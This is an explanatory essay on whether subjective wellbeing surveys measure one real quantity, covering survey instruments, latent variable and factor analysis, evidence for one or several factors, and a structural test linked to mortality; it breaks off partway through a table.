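# Subjective wellbeing: whether it is one real quantity, and what an AI told to maximize it would optimize

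## What do wellbeing surveys ask, and what is a latent variable?

Subjective wellbeing is psychologists' and economists' term for how people evaluate and feel about their own lives. They usually divide it into life satisfaction, which is a person's overall judgement of their life, and positive and negative affect, which are pleasant and unpleasant moods and emotions. Almost all the data come from asking people questions. Marriage researchers, personality psychologists, gerontologists and others wrote these questions between the 1920s and the 1970s. Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *From Happiness Data to Economic Conclusions*, see no particular reason why the questions should capture the quantities that economists now use them to measure.

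Governments have started to act on those answers. *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?* (Prati and Senik, 2026) reports that 85% of the countries in the OECD (a group of mostly rich democracies) that have a national wellbeing framework use life satisfaction in it, and that official British guidance encourages civil servants to weigh a policy's costs and benefits by their effect on life satisfaction. Some researchers have proposed having AI systems maximize similar scores, which makes it more pressing to know what a higher score would mean.

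### What people read and answer

The simplest measure is a single question. Interviewers for the European Social Survey ask, "All things considered, how satisfied are you with your life as a whole nowadays?", and people answer with a whole number from 0 (extremely dissatisfied) to 10 (extremely satisfied). In the United States, respondents to the General Social Survey choose between very happy, pretty happy and not too happy. Britain's Office for National Statistics asks four questions, each on a scale from 0 to 10: how satisfied people are with their life, how worthwhile the things they do feel, how happy they felt yesterday and how anxious they felt yesterday. Someone who likes their life but had a toothache yesterday can rate their life satisfaction 8 and their happiness yesterday 3 without contradiction.

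Hadley Cantril, a pioneer of social surveys, devised a question that defines both ends of its scale. The polling company Gallup uses a version in more than 150 countries. Respondents imagine a ladder with steps from 0 to 10, where the top is "the best possible life for you" and the bottom is the worst, and say which step they feel they stand on now. Researchers often classify the ladder as a measure of life satisfaction, although its wording never mentions being satisfied. Because the wording says "for you", respondents can have very different best lives in mind, as a violinist with arthritis and a healthy teenager might.

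A longer instrument is the Satisfaction With Life Scale (SWLS), which Ed Diener, a psychologist at the University of Illinois, wrote with three colleagues in the 1980s. The respondent rates five statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Three concern the present: "I am satisfied with my life", "The conditions of my life are excellent" and "In most ways, my life is close to my ideal". Two look back. One is about having gotten the important things in life so far, and the other is "If I could live my life over, I would change almost nothing". The total runs from 5 to 35, with 20 as the neutral point. In their scoring guide in *Measuring Subjective and Psychological Well-Being*, Diener and Biswas-Diener (2008) suggest comparing the answers about the present with those about the past, since a gap can reveal whether people see their lives as improving or declining, which the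 total does not show.

To measure how often people have pleasant and unpleasant feelings, which the five statements don't cover, Diener and Biswas-Diener provide a list of sixteen words. Respondents report how often they felt each one over the past four weeks, from 1 (very rarely or never) to 5 (very often or always). Eight words are pleasant (positive, good, pleasant, contented, interested, happy, loving, joyful) and eight are unpleasant (negative, bad, stressed, unpleasant, sad, angry, afraid, depressed). Each group sums to between 8 and 40, and subtracting the unpleasant total from the pleasant one gives the hedonic balance, which can run from −32 to 32. Every word has the same weight, so a shift from "rarely" to "sometimes" lowers the balance by one point whether the word is "stressed" or "depressed". Someone who scores 30 on both groups gets the same balance of 0 as someone who scores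 10 on both, though the first person had both kinds of feeling far more often.

Flourishing scales cover more areas of life. Diener and Biswas-Diener have one with twelve statements, including "People respect me" and others about purpose, housing and income, religious life, and freedom from addiction. *The PERMA-Profiler* (Butler and Kern, 2016) presents a better-known questionnaire, named after the psychologist Martin Seligman's five pillars of wellbeing: positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment. It has 23 questions, answered on a scale from 0 to 10. Each pillar has three questions, such as "How often do you become absorbed in what you are doing?" for engagement and "To what extent do you feel loved?" for relationships. The other eight cover sadness, anger, anxiety, loneliness, physical health and overall happiness. Butler and Kern advise against reducing the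 answers to one flourishing score, because they built the questionnaire to have several dimensions, but their own scoring rules include an "overall wellbeing" average of sixteen of the answers.

### Diener's definition, and what philosophers would make of the items

Most of the field still uses the definition in *Subjective Well-Being* (Diener, 2009), a review first published in 1984. Diener divided subjective wellbeing into judgements of life satisfaction, positive affect and negative affect, following earlier survey work by Andrews and Withey. He separated positive and negative affect because several studies had found them to be nearly independent, a finding that was already controversial when he wrote. He also named three hallmarks of the area: subjective wellbeing lies within the person's own experience, its measures include good things as well as the absence of bad ones, and they usually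 cover the whole of a person's life. Health, comfort, virtue and wealth may influence subjective wellbeing but are not part of it. His 1984 definition therefore excludes several items on his own later flourishing scale, such as those on housing and addiction.

Philosophers instead start by asking what makes a life go well for the person living it. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025), a paper on whether artificial agents could have wellbeing, discusses three leading families of theory: hedonism, desire-satisfactionism and objective list theories.

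Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that pleasant experience outweighs unpleasant experience. For them, the sixteen feeling words come close to measuring wellbeing itself, except that people answer from memory of a whole month. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and colleagues tried to measure experience more closely by asking people at the end of the day to reconstruct it hour by hour and report their state of mind during each activity. Economists have not widely adopted the method, and Benjamin and colleagues suggest that one reason is the cost of collecting the data. To a hedonist, a life satisfaction score is at best a rough clue to the balance of pleasant and unpleasant experience.

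According to desire theories, wellbeing is getting what one wants. The SWLS statement about having gotten the important things in life is about as direct a measure of this as a survey can offer. But wellbeing on this view depends on whether the desires actually came true, and respondents can only report whether they believe they did. A father who wrongly thinks his estranged daughter has forgiven him can sincerely tick 7. Many economists hold a version of this view in which a person's preferences are what they would choose with full information, time to think and no temptation. Benjamin and colleagues accordingly treat survey answers as evidence about preferences, useful where choices are missing or hard to interpret.

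Objective list theorists think that some things, such as friendship, knowledge or achievement, are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them. The flourishing questionnaires come closest to covering such a list, but they record only how people rate their friendships, and an objective list theorist would want to look at the friendships themselves.

These disagreements can change who counts as better off. The 2025 draft essay *Subjective Indicators of Well-Being* describes two hypothetical respondents. The first scores 5 for positive affect, 5 for negative affect and 9 for life satisfaction, and the second scores 8, 2 and 6 on the same measures. A hedonist ranks the second person higher, while anyone who defers to people's own verdicts on their lives ranks the first higher. Diener's definition cannot settle who is better off, because he listed the components without saying how to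 combine them.

### One state behind several answers

A single question measures wellbeing unreliably. Diener reported a reliability of 0.65 for Cantril's ladder over two years, where 1 would mean that people kept exactly the same rank order. With only one question, it is hard to tell how much of the change in order reflects real changes in people's lives and how much is random variation in how they answer. The question's wording can also skew the answers, with no other questions to offset the effect. Psychologists therefore ask several questions and look for what the answers have in common.

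A latent variable is a quantity that researchers do not observe but infer from the answers it should explain. The basic model is one line:

Xᵢ = λᵢη + εᵢ

Here Xᵢ is a person's answer to question i, called an indicator. The Greek letter η (eta) stands for the latent variable, the single state that all the questions are meant to measure. The loading λᵢ (lambda) measures how strongly answers to question i vary with that state. The term εᵢ (epsilon) covers everything else that affects the answer, such as a misread word, a good lunch, or anything peculiar to that question. In the simplest version, the ε's are unrelated to η and to one another, so the answers are correlated only because they all depend on η. Since η has no natural unit, analysts usually set its average to 0 and its standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) to 1, and rescale the answers the same way.

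This example uses the three questions on positive emotion in the PERMA-Profiler. Butler and Kern estimated the loadings below from the answers of 31,966 people. The person in this example has a state one standard deviation above average, so η = 1, and the values of the ε's are made up.

| How often or how far the person feels… | Loading λ | ε (made up) | Answer X = λ × 1 + ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| joyful | 0.86 | +0.20 | 1.06 |
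| positive | 0.87 | −0.10 | 0.77 |
| contented | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.80 |

All three answers are above average, by different amounts, and the researcher sees only the last column. The model can be tested because it predicts how answers should go together across many people. Under the assumptions above, the correlation between any two answers equals the product of their loadings, which is about 0.75 for joyful and positive (0.86 × 0.87), 0.69 for joyful and contented, and 0.70 for positive and contented. The square of a loading is the share of the variation in an answer that the state accounts for in the model, which is 74% for "joyful". One of the engagement items, "How often do you lose track of time while doing something you enjoy?", has a loading of only 0.46 on its own latent variable, so other things account for almost four fifths of the variation.

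When the correlations match, the answers move together in the pattern that one shared state would produce. But three questions yield only three correlations, which a model with three loadings can nearly always reproduce exactly, so a real test needs more questions. Answers can also correlate without a shared state behind them. For example, frequent joy might make people more contented.

### The ruler

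The latent variable model treats the gap between state and answer as noise. Part of the gap may be systematic, because people have to decide for themselves what a 10 is. Call the wellbeing a person actually has their state, and the rule by which they turn it into a number their reporting function. A simple version pictures a ruler that the person lays between the worst and the best life they consider possible:

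report = 10 × (state − worst) / (best − worst)

Someone halfway along the ruler reports 5, wherever the ruler lies. The formula is a rearrangement of one by Prati and Senik, whose version has two parameters, the position of the bottom of the scale and the distance between its steps. In their example, a person whose ruler runs from 0 to 10 and whose state is 8 reports 8. With no change in wellbeing, the same person reports 7.3 if the best life they can imagine rises to 11 while the worst stays at 0, or 6 if both ends of the original ruler move up by 2.

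Rulers can also differ between people at one time, which researchers call scale-use heterogeneity. Two people with the same state of 6 will report 6 and 5 if one person's ruler runs from 0 to 10 and the other's from 0 to 12. Adding more questions does not necessarily fix this. If a woman has a strict standard for a 10 and applies it to joy, positivity and contentment, all three of her answers will be lower, and an analyst who fits the latent variable model will interpret this as a lower η.

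The formula is an idealization. It assumes that people space the numbers evenly between the two ends, and that they have a worst and a best life in mind when they answer. The second assumption is a natural reading of the ladder, but more of a guess for a question that only mentions being "extremely satisfied".

### Several questions in one

"Do these surveys measure wellbeing?" combines several questions that could have different answers. One is how many quantities there are to measure. Busseri's *Toward a Resolution of the Tripartite Structure of Subjective Well-Being* distinguishes four ways researchers have treated Diener's components: as three separate things, as signs of one underlying factor, as a causal system in which feelings influence life satisfaction, and as ingredients of a total score. The choice affects what counts as evidence. A researcher who thinks the components are separate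 can learn something from life satisfaction alone, while one who wants to estimate an underlying factor needs data on all three.

It can be unclear what even a single survey question measures. Economists often put a price on unemployment by comparing its effect on life satisfaction with the effect of income. Benjamin and colleagues show that this figure is a one-time cost if people's answers reflect how well life is going at the moment. If the answers reflect wellbeing over a lifetime, the same figure is a cost for every year (under some simplifying assumptions), so the total is many times higher.

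A wellbeing score might be a constructed measure, like the price of a weekly shopping basket, which summarizes the prices of milk, bread and rice but does not cause them. Or it might measure a common cause of people's survey answers, much as the temperature of a room raises the readings on three thermometers at once. The difference matters to anyone trying to raise wellbeing, because heating the room raises all three readings, while cheaper milk lowers the price of the basket without changing the price of bread.

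Even if wellbeing is one real quantity with real effects, survey scores may not be comparable between two people, between the step from 3 to 4 and the step from 7 to 8, or between 1980 and today. Comparisons over time are especially hard because, as Prati and Senik point out, two different processes could produce the same flat line of reported life satisfaction. After their lives improve, people's state may drift back to its old level, which psychologists call hedonic adaptation. Or their state may stay higher while they raise the standard for each score, which is called rescaling.

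## Do life satisfaction, hedonic balance and flourishing scales measure one thing or several?

People who report high life satisfaction also tend to report more pleasant feelings and fewer unpleasant ones, and to score higher on flourishing questionnaires. Psychologists agree on this but disagree about whether the scores correlate strongly enough to count as measures of one quantity. The answer depends heavily on which questions they ask and which statistical model they fit.

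### How factor analysis counts

Factor analysis is the standard way to work out how many latent variables, or factors, a set of answers requires. Suppose a survey has two questions about satisfaction and two about feeling, each with a loading of 0.8 on its own factor. Two questions about the same thing should then correlate 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and a satisfaction question and a feeling question should correlate 0.64 times the correlation between the factors. If the factors correlate 0.5, that gives 0.32, and the questions form two visible groups. If the factors correlate perfectly, every pair of questions correlates 0.64 and one factor is enough. If they correlate 0.95, a satisfaction question and a feeling question correlate 0.61, which is hard to tell from 0.64 without a large sample.

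Real answers never match a model exactly, so analysts measure the mismatch. Two common measures are the comparative fit index (CFI) and the root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA). A perfect match has a CFI of 1 and an RMSEA of 0. By convention, the CFI should be above 0.95 and the RMSEA below 0.08. Extra factors nearly always improve the fit because they give the model more freedom, so analysts have to judge whether the improvement is worth the added complexity.

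In a confirmatory analysis, the researcher decides beforehand which factor each question belongs to and fixes its loadings on the other factors at zero. In an exploratory analysis, every question may load on every factor. The choice matters here because people probably consult their feelings when deciding whether they are satisfied with their lives, so their answers may depend on both factors. A confirmatory model that ties each question to one factor can only reproduce the extra correlation by making the factors correlate more. Simulations show that this can make the estimated correlation between the factors too high, as Goodman, Disabato and colleagues (2017) acknowledge in *Measuring well-being*.

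### Correcting for unreliable scores

Random error pulls in the other direction, since it makes two scores look less alike than the things they measure. A score's reliability is the share of its variation that is not random error. To estimate what the correlation would be without the error, researchers divide:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

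If two scales correlate 0.70 and have reliabilities of 0.85 and 0.80, their correlation corrected for measurement error is 0.70 / √0.68, or about 0.85. With those reliabilities, even two measures of the same thing would correlate only about 0.82.

Two scales pass the test for measuring one thing if their corrected correlation is near 1. *Empirical Relationships Among Five Types of Well-Being* (Margolis, Schwitzgebel and colleagues, 2021) sets out this test, and one of its data sets shows how the test can mislead. In it, 252 people listed the six most important things they wanted in life, rated how far they were fulfilling each one, and then rated how satisfied they were with that. The fulfilment and satisfaction scores correlated 0.77. Two weeks later most of the group answered again, and the new scores correlated 0.78 (fulfilment) and 0.75 (satisfaction) with the old ones. Using these figures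 as the reliabilities gives a corrected correlation of 1.01, which is impossible. A likely reason is that any change of mood or circumstance over the two weeks counts as error, whereas two answers given within minutes of each other share the same mood. The formula removes only random error, so the corrected correlation still includes the effect of anything else that pushes both scores in the same direction.

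Most of the studies below report correlations between latent variables. These correlations are already corrected in a similar way, because the model assigns the random error in each answer to that answer's ε.

### The case for one factor

Goodman and colleagues tested whether the PERMA questionnaire measures a different kind of wellbeing from the one in Diener's older three-part model. They recruited 517 American adults online to complete the SWLS, one question on happiness, three on negative emotions and the fifteen PERMA questions. In a confirmatory factor model with one factor for each theory, the two factors correlated at 0.98.

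Part of that correlation could arise because both sides ask about pleasant feelings. But when the researchers moved PERMA's positive emotions to the subjective wellbeing factor, the correlation was still 0.94, and when they dropped positive emotions and happiness, it was 0.95. They then compared how the two factors related to 24 character strengths, such as gratitude and curiosity. The correlations differed by 0.02 on average and by at most 0.07, for self-regulation, though two factors that correlate 0.98 can't differ much on this test. The researchers also sorted respondents by their pattern of scores and settled on three groups, which scored low, medium and high on everything, so no group was satisfied but lacking in meaning, or the reverse.

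The scales are not interchangeable, despite the correlation of 0.98. The next table applies the correction to the correlations between life satisfaction and the other scores in the same data, using the reliabilities that Goodman and colleagues report.

| Life satisfaction with… | Observed correlation | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Positive emotions | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Accomplishment | 0.66 | 0.77 |
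| Relationships | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Meaning | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Negative emotions | −0.53 | −0.63 |
| Engagement | 0.38 | 0.52 |

None of these is close to 1. The PERMA factor represents what the five elements have in common, and whatever is specific to engagement goes into an ε and doesn't affect the 0.98. So the figure means that the common cores of the two sets of scores are nearly the same. Goodman and colleagues accept this. They describe wellbeing as one factor with distinct facets, and do not think that positive affect and meaning are the same thing.

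Larger studies have given similar results for hedonic wellbeing (feelings and satisfaction) and eudaimonic wellbeing, a term from Aristotle that psychologists use for meaning, growth and good functioning. In a study of 7,617 people from more than 100 countries, Disabato and others (2016) found that the two correlated above 0.90 in each of seven world regions. Disabato, Goodman and Kashdan (2025), in *The hierarchical framework of wellbeing (HiFWB)*, add that a single factor fitted those data fairly well, with a CFI of 0.963 and an RMSEA of 0.068. However, between 56% and 82% of the participants came from rich Western countries, depending on which countries are counted as such.

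Kaufman, Horton and colleagues make the most direct argument for combining all the measures into one score in *The Unity of Well-Being* (2022). They used 24 questions answered by 2,000 American adults, a sample closely matched to the census: the five SWLS statements, eight questions on satisfaction with areas of life such as health and safety, four on happiness, three on positive affect and four on negative affect. They fitted a bifactor model, in which each answer depends on a general factor shared by all 24 questions and a separate factor for its own group. For example, one life satisfaction question had a loading of 0.73 on the general factor and 0.54 on the life satisfaction factor, so the general factor accounts for 53% of the variation in its answers and the life satisfaction factor for 29%.

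The general factor accounted for 67% of the variation that the factors explained across all the questions, and for 83% of the variation in people's total scores. With the general factor removed, little reliable information remained in the separate scales (13% to 34% of the variation in their scores). Kaufman and colleagues conclude that researchers can combine all 24 answers into one score.

That 83% is less impressive than it looks, because adding up scores cancels out what is peculiar to each. Even if five scores correlated only 0.6 with one another, 88% of the variation in their sum would come from what they share. The same data set also contains good evidence for several factors. A one-factor model fitted badly (RMSEA 0.124), while a model with five factors, roughly one for each scale, fitted better (0.043). In a two-factor model, thirteen questions on satisfaction formed one factor and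 eleven on happiness and feeling formed the other, and the two correlated 0.71.

### Seligman's building blocks

Martin Seligman, whose theory the 0.98 correlation was used to challenge, disputes the conclusion but not the figure. In his reply, *PERMA and the building blocks of well-being* (2018), he writes that he had doubted whether any single indicator of overall wellbeing existed, and that the result convinced him that subjective wellbeing probably is one. But he had proposed PERMA as a list of the components of wellbeing, not as a new kind of wellbeing. On his reading, we should expect the whole to correlate at 0.98 with a combination of its parts. The parts correlate less strongly with each other, from 0.37 (engagement and relationships) to 0.79 (meaning and accomplishment).

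He uses a baseball analogy in which fans rate pitchers overall and also rate their fast ball, curve ball and knuckle ball, and the three ratings together predict the overall rating almost perfectly. If a coach concluded that the three pitches were redundant, he could only tell his players to "Pitch well!" He has to consider the pitches separately to know what his players should practise.

This is a good answer to the charge that the elements are useless, but a weaker argument that they are the elements of wellbeing. People who feel good about life in general may rate their relationships and achievements more generously, just as fans who admire a pitcher may rate all of his pitches highly, and the correlations would look much the same. Seligman concedes that such a halo effect probably inflates the correlations in Goodman's data, and that other causes could link the elements, as a strong throwing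 arm improves both the fast ball and the curve ball. He wants researchers to collect a husband's view of the marriage and an employer's view of the accomplishments, and to follow people over time.

The 0.98 correlation is also not evidence for these five elements over others. Seligman himself names health, vitality and responsibility as further candidates. Goodman and colleagues cite a review that counted 196 facets across 99 wellbeing questionnaires, and they point out that there are about 2.3 billion ways to choose five of them. Since most of these facets probably correlate with one another, many of those lists would presumably pass the same test.

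### The case for several factors

Goodman and colleagues also ran an exploratory analysis in which every score could load on both of two factors. This model fitted better than the single-factor model (an RMSEA of 0.06 against 0.10). The two factors correlated 0.85, so more than a quarter of the variation in each was not shared with the other. The factors matched neither theory. One comprised life satisfaction, happiness, positive emotions, negative emotions and relationships, and the other comprised engagement, meaning and accomplishment. The researchers still preferred one factor, partly because happiness had a loading above 1 in the two-factor model, which often means that a model has too many factors. But when they left out the happiness question, the problem disappeared and the correlation barely changed (0.86).

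In other exploratory analyses, the factors are much more distinct. Disabato and colleagues describe a study by Mohsen Joshanloo in which subjective, psychological and social wellbeing correlated only between 0.30 and 0.60. He and others later found the same three-part structure in several other countries. Goodman and colleagues report that no correlation between the factors was above 0.71 in the Dutch, New Zealand and Iranian samples. Self-acceptance, which is officially part of psychological wellbeing, loaded mostly on the subjective factor, so these factors did not quite match their labels. *A two-dimensional conceptual framework for understanding mental well-being* reports a similar division, with scales of autonomy, personal growth and purpose clustered at one end of a dimension and scales of feeling and satisfaction at the other.

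*A Cross-Cultural Evaluation of Diener's Tripartite Model of Subjective Well-Being*, by Jovanović, Rudnev and colleagues, is the most thorough test of Diener's three components. The researchers pooled data on 8,860 students in 16 countries who had completed the SWLS and a list of twelve feelings. A model with three correlated factors fitted well in every sample. The full bifactor model, which adds a general factor to those three, had estimation problems in 15 of the 17 samples. In some it produced impossible results, such as negative variances, and in three it gave no solution. Simpler versions of the general factor worked better but improved the fit so little that the researchers judged them an unnecessary complication.

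Outside India, life satisfaction correlated 0.58 with positive affect on average and −0.42 with negative affect, while the two kinds of affect correlated −0.57. These are correlations between latent variables, so random error cannot explain why they are so far from 1 or −1. Together, they imply that the two kinds of feeling account for only about 35% of the variation in life satisfaction. The correlation between satisfaction and positive affect varied widely between countries, from 0.29 in Turkey to 0.69 in Italy and South Africa. In both Indian samples, negative affect had no significant correlation with life satisfaction or positive affect.

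These results could still reflect a common factor, because a single factor can reproduce all three average correlations exactly. Its loadings would be about 0.89 for positive affect, 0.65 for life satisfaction and −0.64 for negative affect, so it would consist largely of pleasant feeling. The bifactor model may have failed so often because a general factor like this left almost nothing for a separate positive affect factor to explain.

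The general factor differs in other studies. In the data of Kaufman and colleagues, the questions most closely tied to it were about being a happy person. In *Validation of a general subjective well-being factor using Classical Test Theory*, the questions on harmony in life measured almost nothing but the general factor (98%), which accounted for 72% in the satisfaction questions but only 25% for positive affect and 32% for negative affect. That study measured affect with a popular list of mostly high-energy emotions, such as excitement and hostility, which leaves out plain happiness and sadness. Jovanović and colleagues conclude that whether a meaningful general factor appears at all depends on the measures, so two researchers who both report "a general factor of wellbeing" may well have found different things. *Competing Models of the Structure of Subjective Well-Being* (Jovanović, 2024)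 later compared rival models across six samples and 9,304 people, and still describes the meaning of the general factor as unresolved.

Margolis and colleagues measured five kinds of wellbeing that philosophers distinguish: pleasant experience, life satisfaction, fulfilled desires, "high-brow" goods such as virtue and creativity, and "low-brow" goods. They measured the last with their Rich and Sexy Well-Being Scale, which asks about wealth, sex, beauty and status. In three samples of 303 to 504 people, all five correlated highly with one another, but the correlations generally stayed clearly below 1 even after correction for unreliability. The five kinds also differed in their links with personality and demographics.

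### Income

Income is the most famous case in which satisfaction and feeling seemed to diverge. In *High Income Improves Evaluation of Life But Not Emotional Well-Being* (2010), Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton analysed more than 450,000 responses to a Gallup survey of Americans. Scores on Cantril's ladder kept rising with income, by roughly the same amount for each doubling. People's feelings on the previous day also improved with income, but only up to about $75,000 a year.

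The psychologist Matthew Killingsworth challenged the plateau in *Experienced Well-Being Rises with Income, Even Above $75,000 per Year* (2021). He used a phone app to ask about 33,000 employed Americans how they felt at random moments, on a continuous scale, and their average feelings kept improving well above $75,000. He, Kahneman and the psychologist Barbara Mellers then reanalysed his data in *Income and Emotional Well-Being* (2023). They found that happiness levelled off only among the least happy people and kept rising with income among the rest. The earlier survey had used yes-or-no questions about feelings, and so many people gave the happiest answers that the results did not distinguish moderately happy people from very happy ones.

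The plateau is therefore poor evidence that satisfaction and feeling are separate. Kahneman and Deaton also found more direct evidence. Income and education were more closely related to ladder scores, while health, loneliness, smoking and caring for a relative were relatively stronger predictors of daily feelings. Two measures of one state should have the same strongest predictors, although the crude questions about feelings may account for some of the difference.

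### A hierarchy

Disabato and colleagues try to account for both sets of results by comparing wellbeing to intelligence. People who do well on one kind of intelligence test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the common factor "g" while still studying vocabulary or memory separately. Disabato and colleagues call the equivalent factor for wellbeing "h", for happiness, and define it as "the experience of personally valued fulfillment within one's life". Their model has three further levels below h.

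| Level | What it contains |
|---|---|
| General | The single factor "h" |
| Lenses | Subjective, psychological and social wellbeing |
| Contents | Affect and appraisal; meaning-making and self-concept; community and personal relationships |
| Characteristics | Narrow constructs such as positive affect, life satisfaction, purpose in life and self-esteem |

In this scheme, life satisfaction and positive affect are distinct characteristics that share a parent two levels up. A researcher predicting who will stay healthy might use "h", while one studying the effects of bereavement would want the individual characteristics. Disabato and colleagues cite personality research to show that moderate correlations are compatible with a broad factor. Facets of conscientiousness, such as orderliness and diligence, correlated 0.43 on average in one study, yet psychologists still find the broad trait useful.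 Positive affect and meaning in life correlate similarly, often between 0.38 and 0.54.

The evidence is stronger for some levels than for others. In all six samples that the paper cites for the general factor, "h", models with several factors fitted significantly better. The case for "h" is that the improvement was often too small to matter. No factor analysis has tested the third level as proposed. The paper's example omits autonomy because it may not mean the same thing outside the West, and most of the data come from Western countries, which have about 12% of the world's population.

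A more general worry is that a hierarchy can fit nearly any result, because high correlations support its upper levels and low ones support its lower levels. A result like the one in the Indian samples, where unpleasant feelings were unrelated to satisfaction, would count against "h" if it turned out to be common. The framework is a sensible way to classify measures of wellbeing, and it would stop researchers from presenting a new mixture of old scales as a new kind of wellbeing. But it does not add evidence that people have "h" in the way that they have a body temperature. Disabato and colleagues say that they care more about the hierarchical structure than about any particular list of constructs.

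### From correlation to identity

A very high correlation between scales can have causes other than a single underlying quantity. In nearly all of these studies, each person answered every question in one sitting. Goodman and colleagues also put all the scales into the same format, from "Not like me at all" to "Very much like me", to make the survey less tiring. A good mood that day, or a habit of ticking high numbers, would raise all of a person's scores together.

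As a rough calculation, suppose that two states really correlate 0.60, and that the same habit of answering high or low accounts for a fifth of the variation in each measured factor. The measured factors will then correlate 0.8 × 0.60 + 0.2 = 0.68. For them to correlate 0.98, the habit would have to account for 95% of the variation, which is hard to believe. Shared method therefore probably inflates the correlations but does not fully explain them. The little evidence from outside observers fits this. Goodman and colleagues know of only one study that used other people's ratings to look for separate types of wellbeing, and it did not find them either.

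The way questions are asked can also make one thing look like several. In the data of Kaufman and colleagues, the questions about negative affect were the only ones with yes-or-no answers, and they appeared together in one block. One of the four happiness questions described people who are "generally not very happy", and it grouped with negative affect rather than with the other happiness questions. Unhappiness may be a separate dimension, or people may just respond differently to negatively worded questions. Goodman and colleagues cite earlier research in which such questions formed their own factor for that reason alone. Some of the five factors may therefore reflect the layout of the questionnaire.

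The separation between satisfaction and feeling is harder to dismiss because it appears with different questions, in many countries, and in correlations corrected for random error. The evidence that flourishing scales measure something separate from Diener's trio (life satisfaction, positive affect and negative affect) is much weaker. When people rate their own meaning and relationships, what those ratings have in common is close to what their ratings of satisfaction and mood have in common, with engagement the main element of flourishing that seems distinct.

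This evidence describes how people differ from one another at one time, and it is a poor guide to the effects of an intervention. Across a population, the lengths of people's left and right legs correlate almost perfectly, so factor analysis would find one dimension of leg length, but a badly set fracture shortens only one leg. Similarly, even if engagement and relationships correlate strongly in surveys, a course that teaches people to become absorbed in their work could raise engagement without changing their relationships, or could even harm those relationships through longer hours. Seligman calls for trials that target one element and measure the others too. When he wrote in 2018, little was known about which interventions change which elements.

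## Is there a real state behind the answers, or only a summary of them?

If a course made people more absorbed in their work but didn't change their relationships, their flourishing scores would go up. On the constructed reading, the score is a total of its components, and the course raised one of them. On the common-cause reading, the result is harder to explain, because a rise in people's underlying state should have improved their relationships too. On a third reading, wellbeing is a causal system in which feelings and satisfaction affect one another, with no further state behind them. The philosopher Michael Bishop takes wellbeing itself to be a causal network, according to Lange and Grünbaum (2023) in *Measurement Scepticism, Construct Validation, and Methodology of Well-Being Theorising*.

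### What the latent variable model takes for granted

The latent variable model assumes a common cause of people's answers. In *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2003) argue that psychologists who use the model have to be realists, who accept that the latent variable exists independently of their measurements. The paper argues against the constructivist view that the variable is a product of the human mind and the operationalist view that it is only a weighted total of the answers.

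Operationalism holds that a concept means no more than the procedure for measuring it. On this view, a test made of questions a and b measures one thing, and a test made of b and c measures another. An operationalist therefore can't even ask whether a, b and c all measure the same thing, which is the question factor analysts want to answer.

The more general argument is that a score can contain error only if there is a true value for it to differ from. Suppose John scores 27 on the SWLS and Jane scores 25. Under the model, random error affects both scores, and a psychologist can calculate the probability that Jane is really more satisfied than John. That calculation makes sense only if each of them has a true level of satisfaction. Estimating a loading likewise assumes that there is a true loading to estimate.

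Borsboom and colleagues call this kind of model reflective, because the answers reflect the latent variable. In a formative model, the indicators make up the variable instead. Their example is socioeconomic status, which sociologists work out from income, education and neighbourhood. A person's status rises because their pay does, not the other way round. A sociologist can use the concept without believing that status exists apart from these indicators.

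The argument describes well what users of the model are committed to, but it does not show that they are right. Borsboom and colleagues accept that a model can fit when no latent variable exists. They cite Wood (1978), who showed that if people toss coins and a researcher scores the results like test answers, a standard latent variable model fits the scores perfectly. The argument from error is also compatible with the constructed reading. A statistician who misreads the price of milk can get the price of a shopping basket wrong, so the basket has a true price. Milk and bread still have no common cause. Similarly, people can be wrong about John and Jane only if something about John and Jane has a true value, but that something could be several things.

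Realists may also have to accept a weaker claim than they want. Borsboom and colleagues hold that we can learn almost nothing about any one person from a model fitted to differences between people. Such a model might explain why Ann gives higher answers than Ben without implying that Ann's answers would all rise if her state improved. Weinberger (2015) objected that a latent variable can't be a cause unless it is a cause within individuals. In his reply, *What is causal about individual differences?* (2015), Borsboom credits Weinberger with spelling out how strong these models' assumptions are. People who want to improve lives need the claim about individuals, because they hope to improve Ann's state and not just explain how she differs from Ben.

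### Testing for a state that nobody can observe

Researchers can't observe the latent variable, but they can test what would follow if it were a common cause of the answers. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt (2020), in *A statistical test to reject the structural interpretation of a latent factor model*, distinguish two claims that psychologists often treat as one. The basic model, the earlier equation Xᵢ = λᵢη + εᵢ, describes how the answers correlate. The structural interpretation adds that everything that affects the answers does so through η, and that the individual answers have no effects of their own. Factor analysis tests only the basic model, which could fit perfectly even if each answer had its own causes and effects.

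To derive the test, take any other variable that divides people into two groups, such as whether they took a course. Under the structural interpretation, once we know a person's η, their group gives no further information about how they will answer. The error terms average out to zero, so within each group:

average of Xᵢ = λᵢ × average of η

Subtracting one group from the other gives:

difference in Xᵢ = λᵢ × difference in η

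The difference in η is unknown, but it is the same number for every item. Dividing each item's difference by its loading must therefore always give the same result:

difference in X₁ / λ₁ = difference in X₂ / λ₂

Suppose two items have loadings of 0.8 and 0.6, and a randomized trial of the course raises the first by 0.40 standard deviations. If the course works through the shared state η alone, it must have raised η by 0.40 / 0.8 = 0.50, and the second item must have risen by 0.6 × 0.50 = 0.30. If the second item rose by only 0.10 or didn't move, the course did not work through one shared state alone, however well the one-factor model fitted beforehand.

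The same reasoning applies to outcomes. Researchers can compare the answers given years before by people who later died and by people who survived, without knowing what caused what. Poverty, for instance, might both lower satisfaction and shorten lives. If it affects the answers only by lowering the shared state, the gaps between the two groups' answers will still be proportional to the loadings.

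### Life satisfaction and mortality

VanderWeele and Vansteelandt applied the test to the SWLS, which has a strong record in factor analysis and, by their count, more than 34,000 citations. They used the Health and Retirement Study, a long-running survey of older Americans, 12,998 of whom Kim and others (2020) had already followed for four years. After adjustment for age, wealth, illness, smoking, personality and many other factors, the risk of dying for people in the top third for life satisfaction was 0.74 times that for people in the bottom third (95% confidence interval 0.64 to 0.87). Kim and others then repeated the analysis for each of the SWLS's five statements.

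| Statement | Risk ratio for death within four years | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| "In most ways my life is close to my ideal" | 0.75 | 0.61–0.91 |
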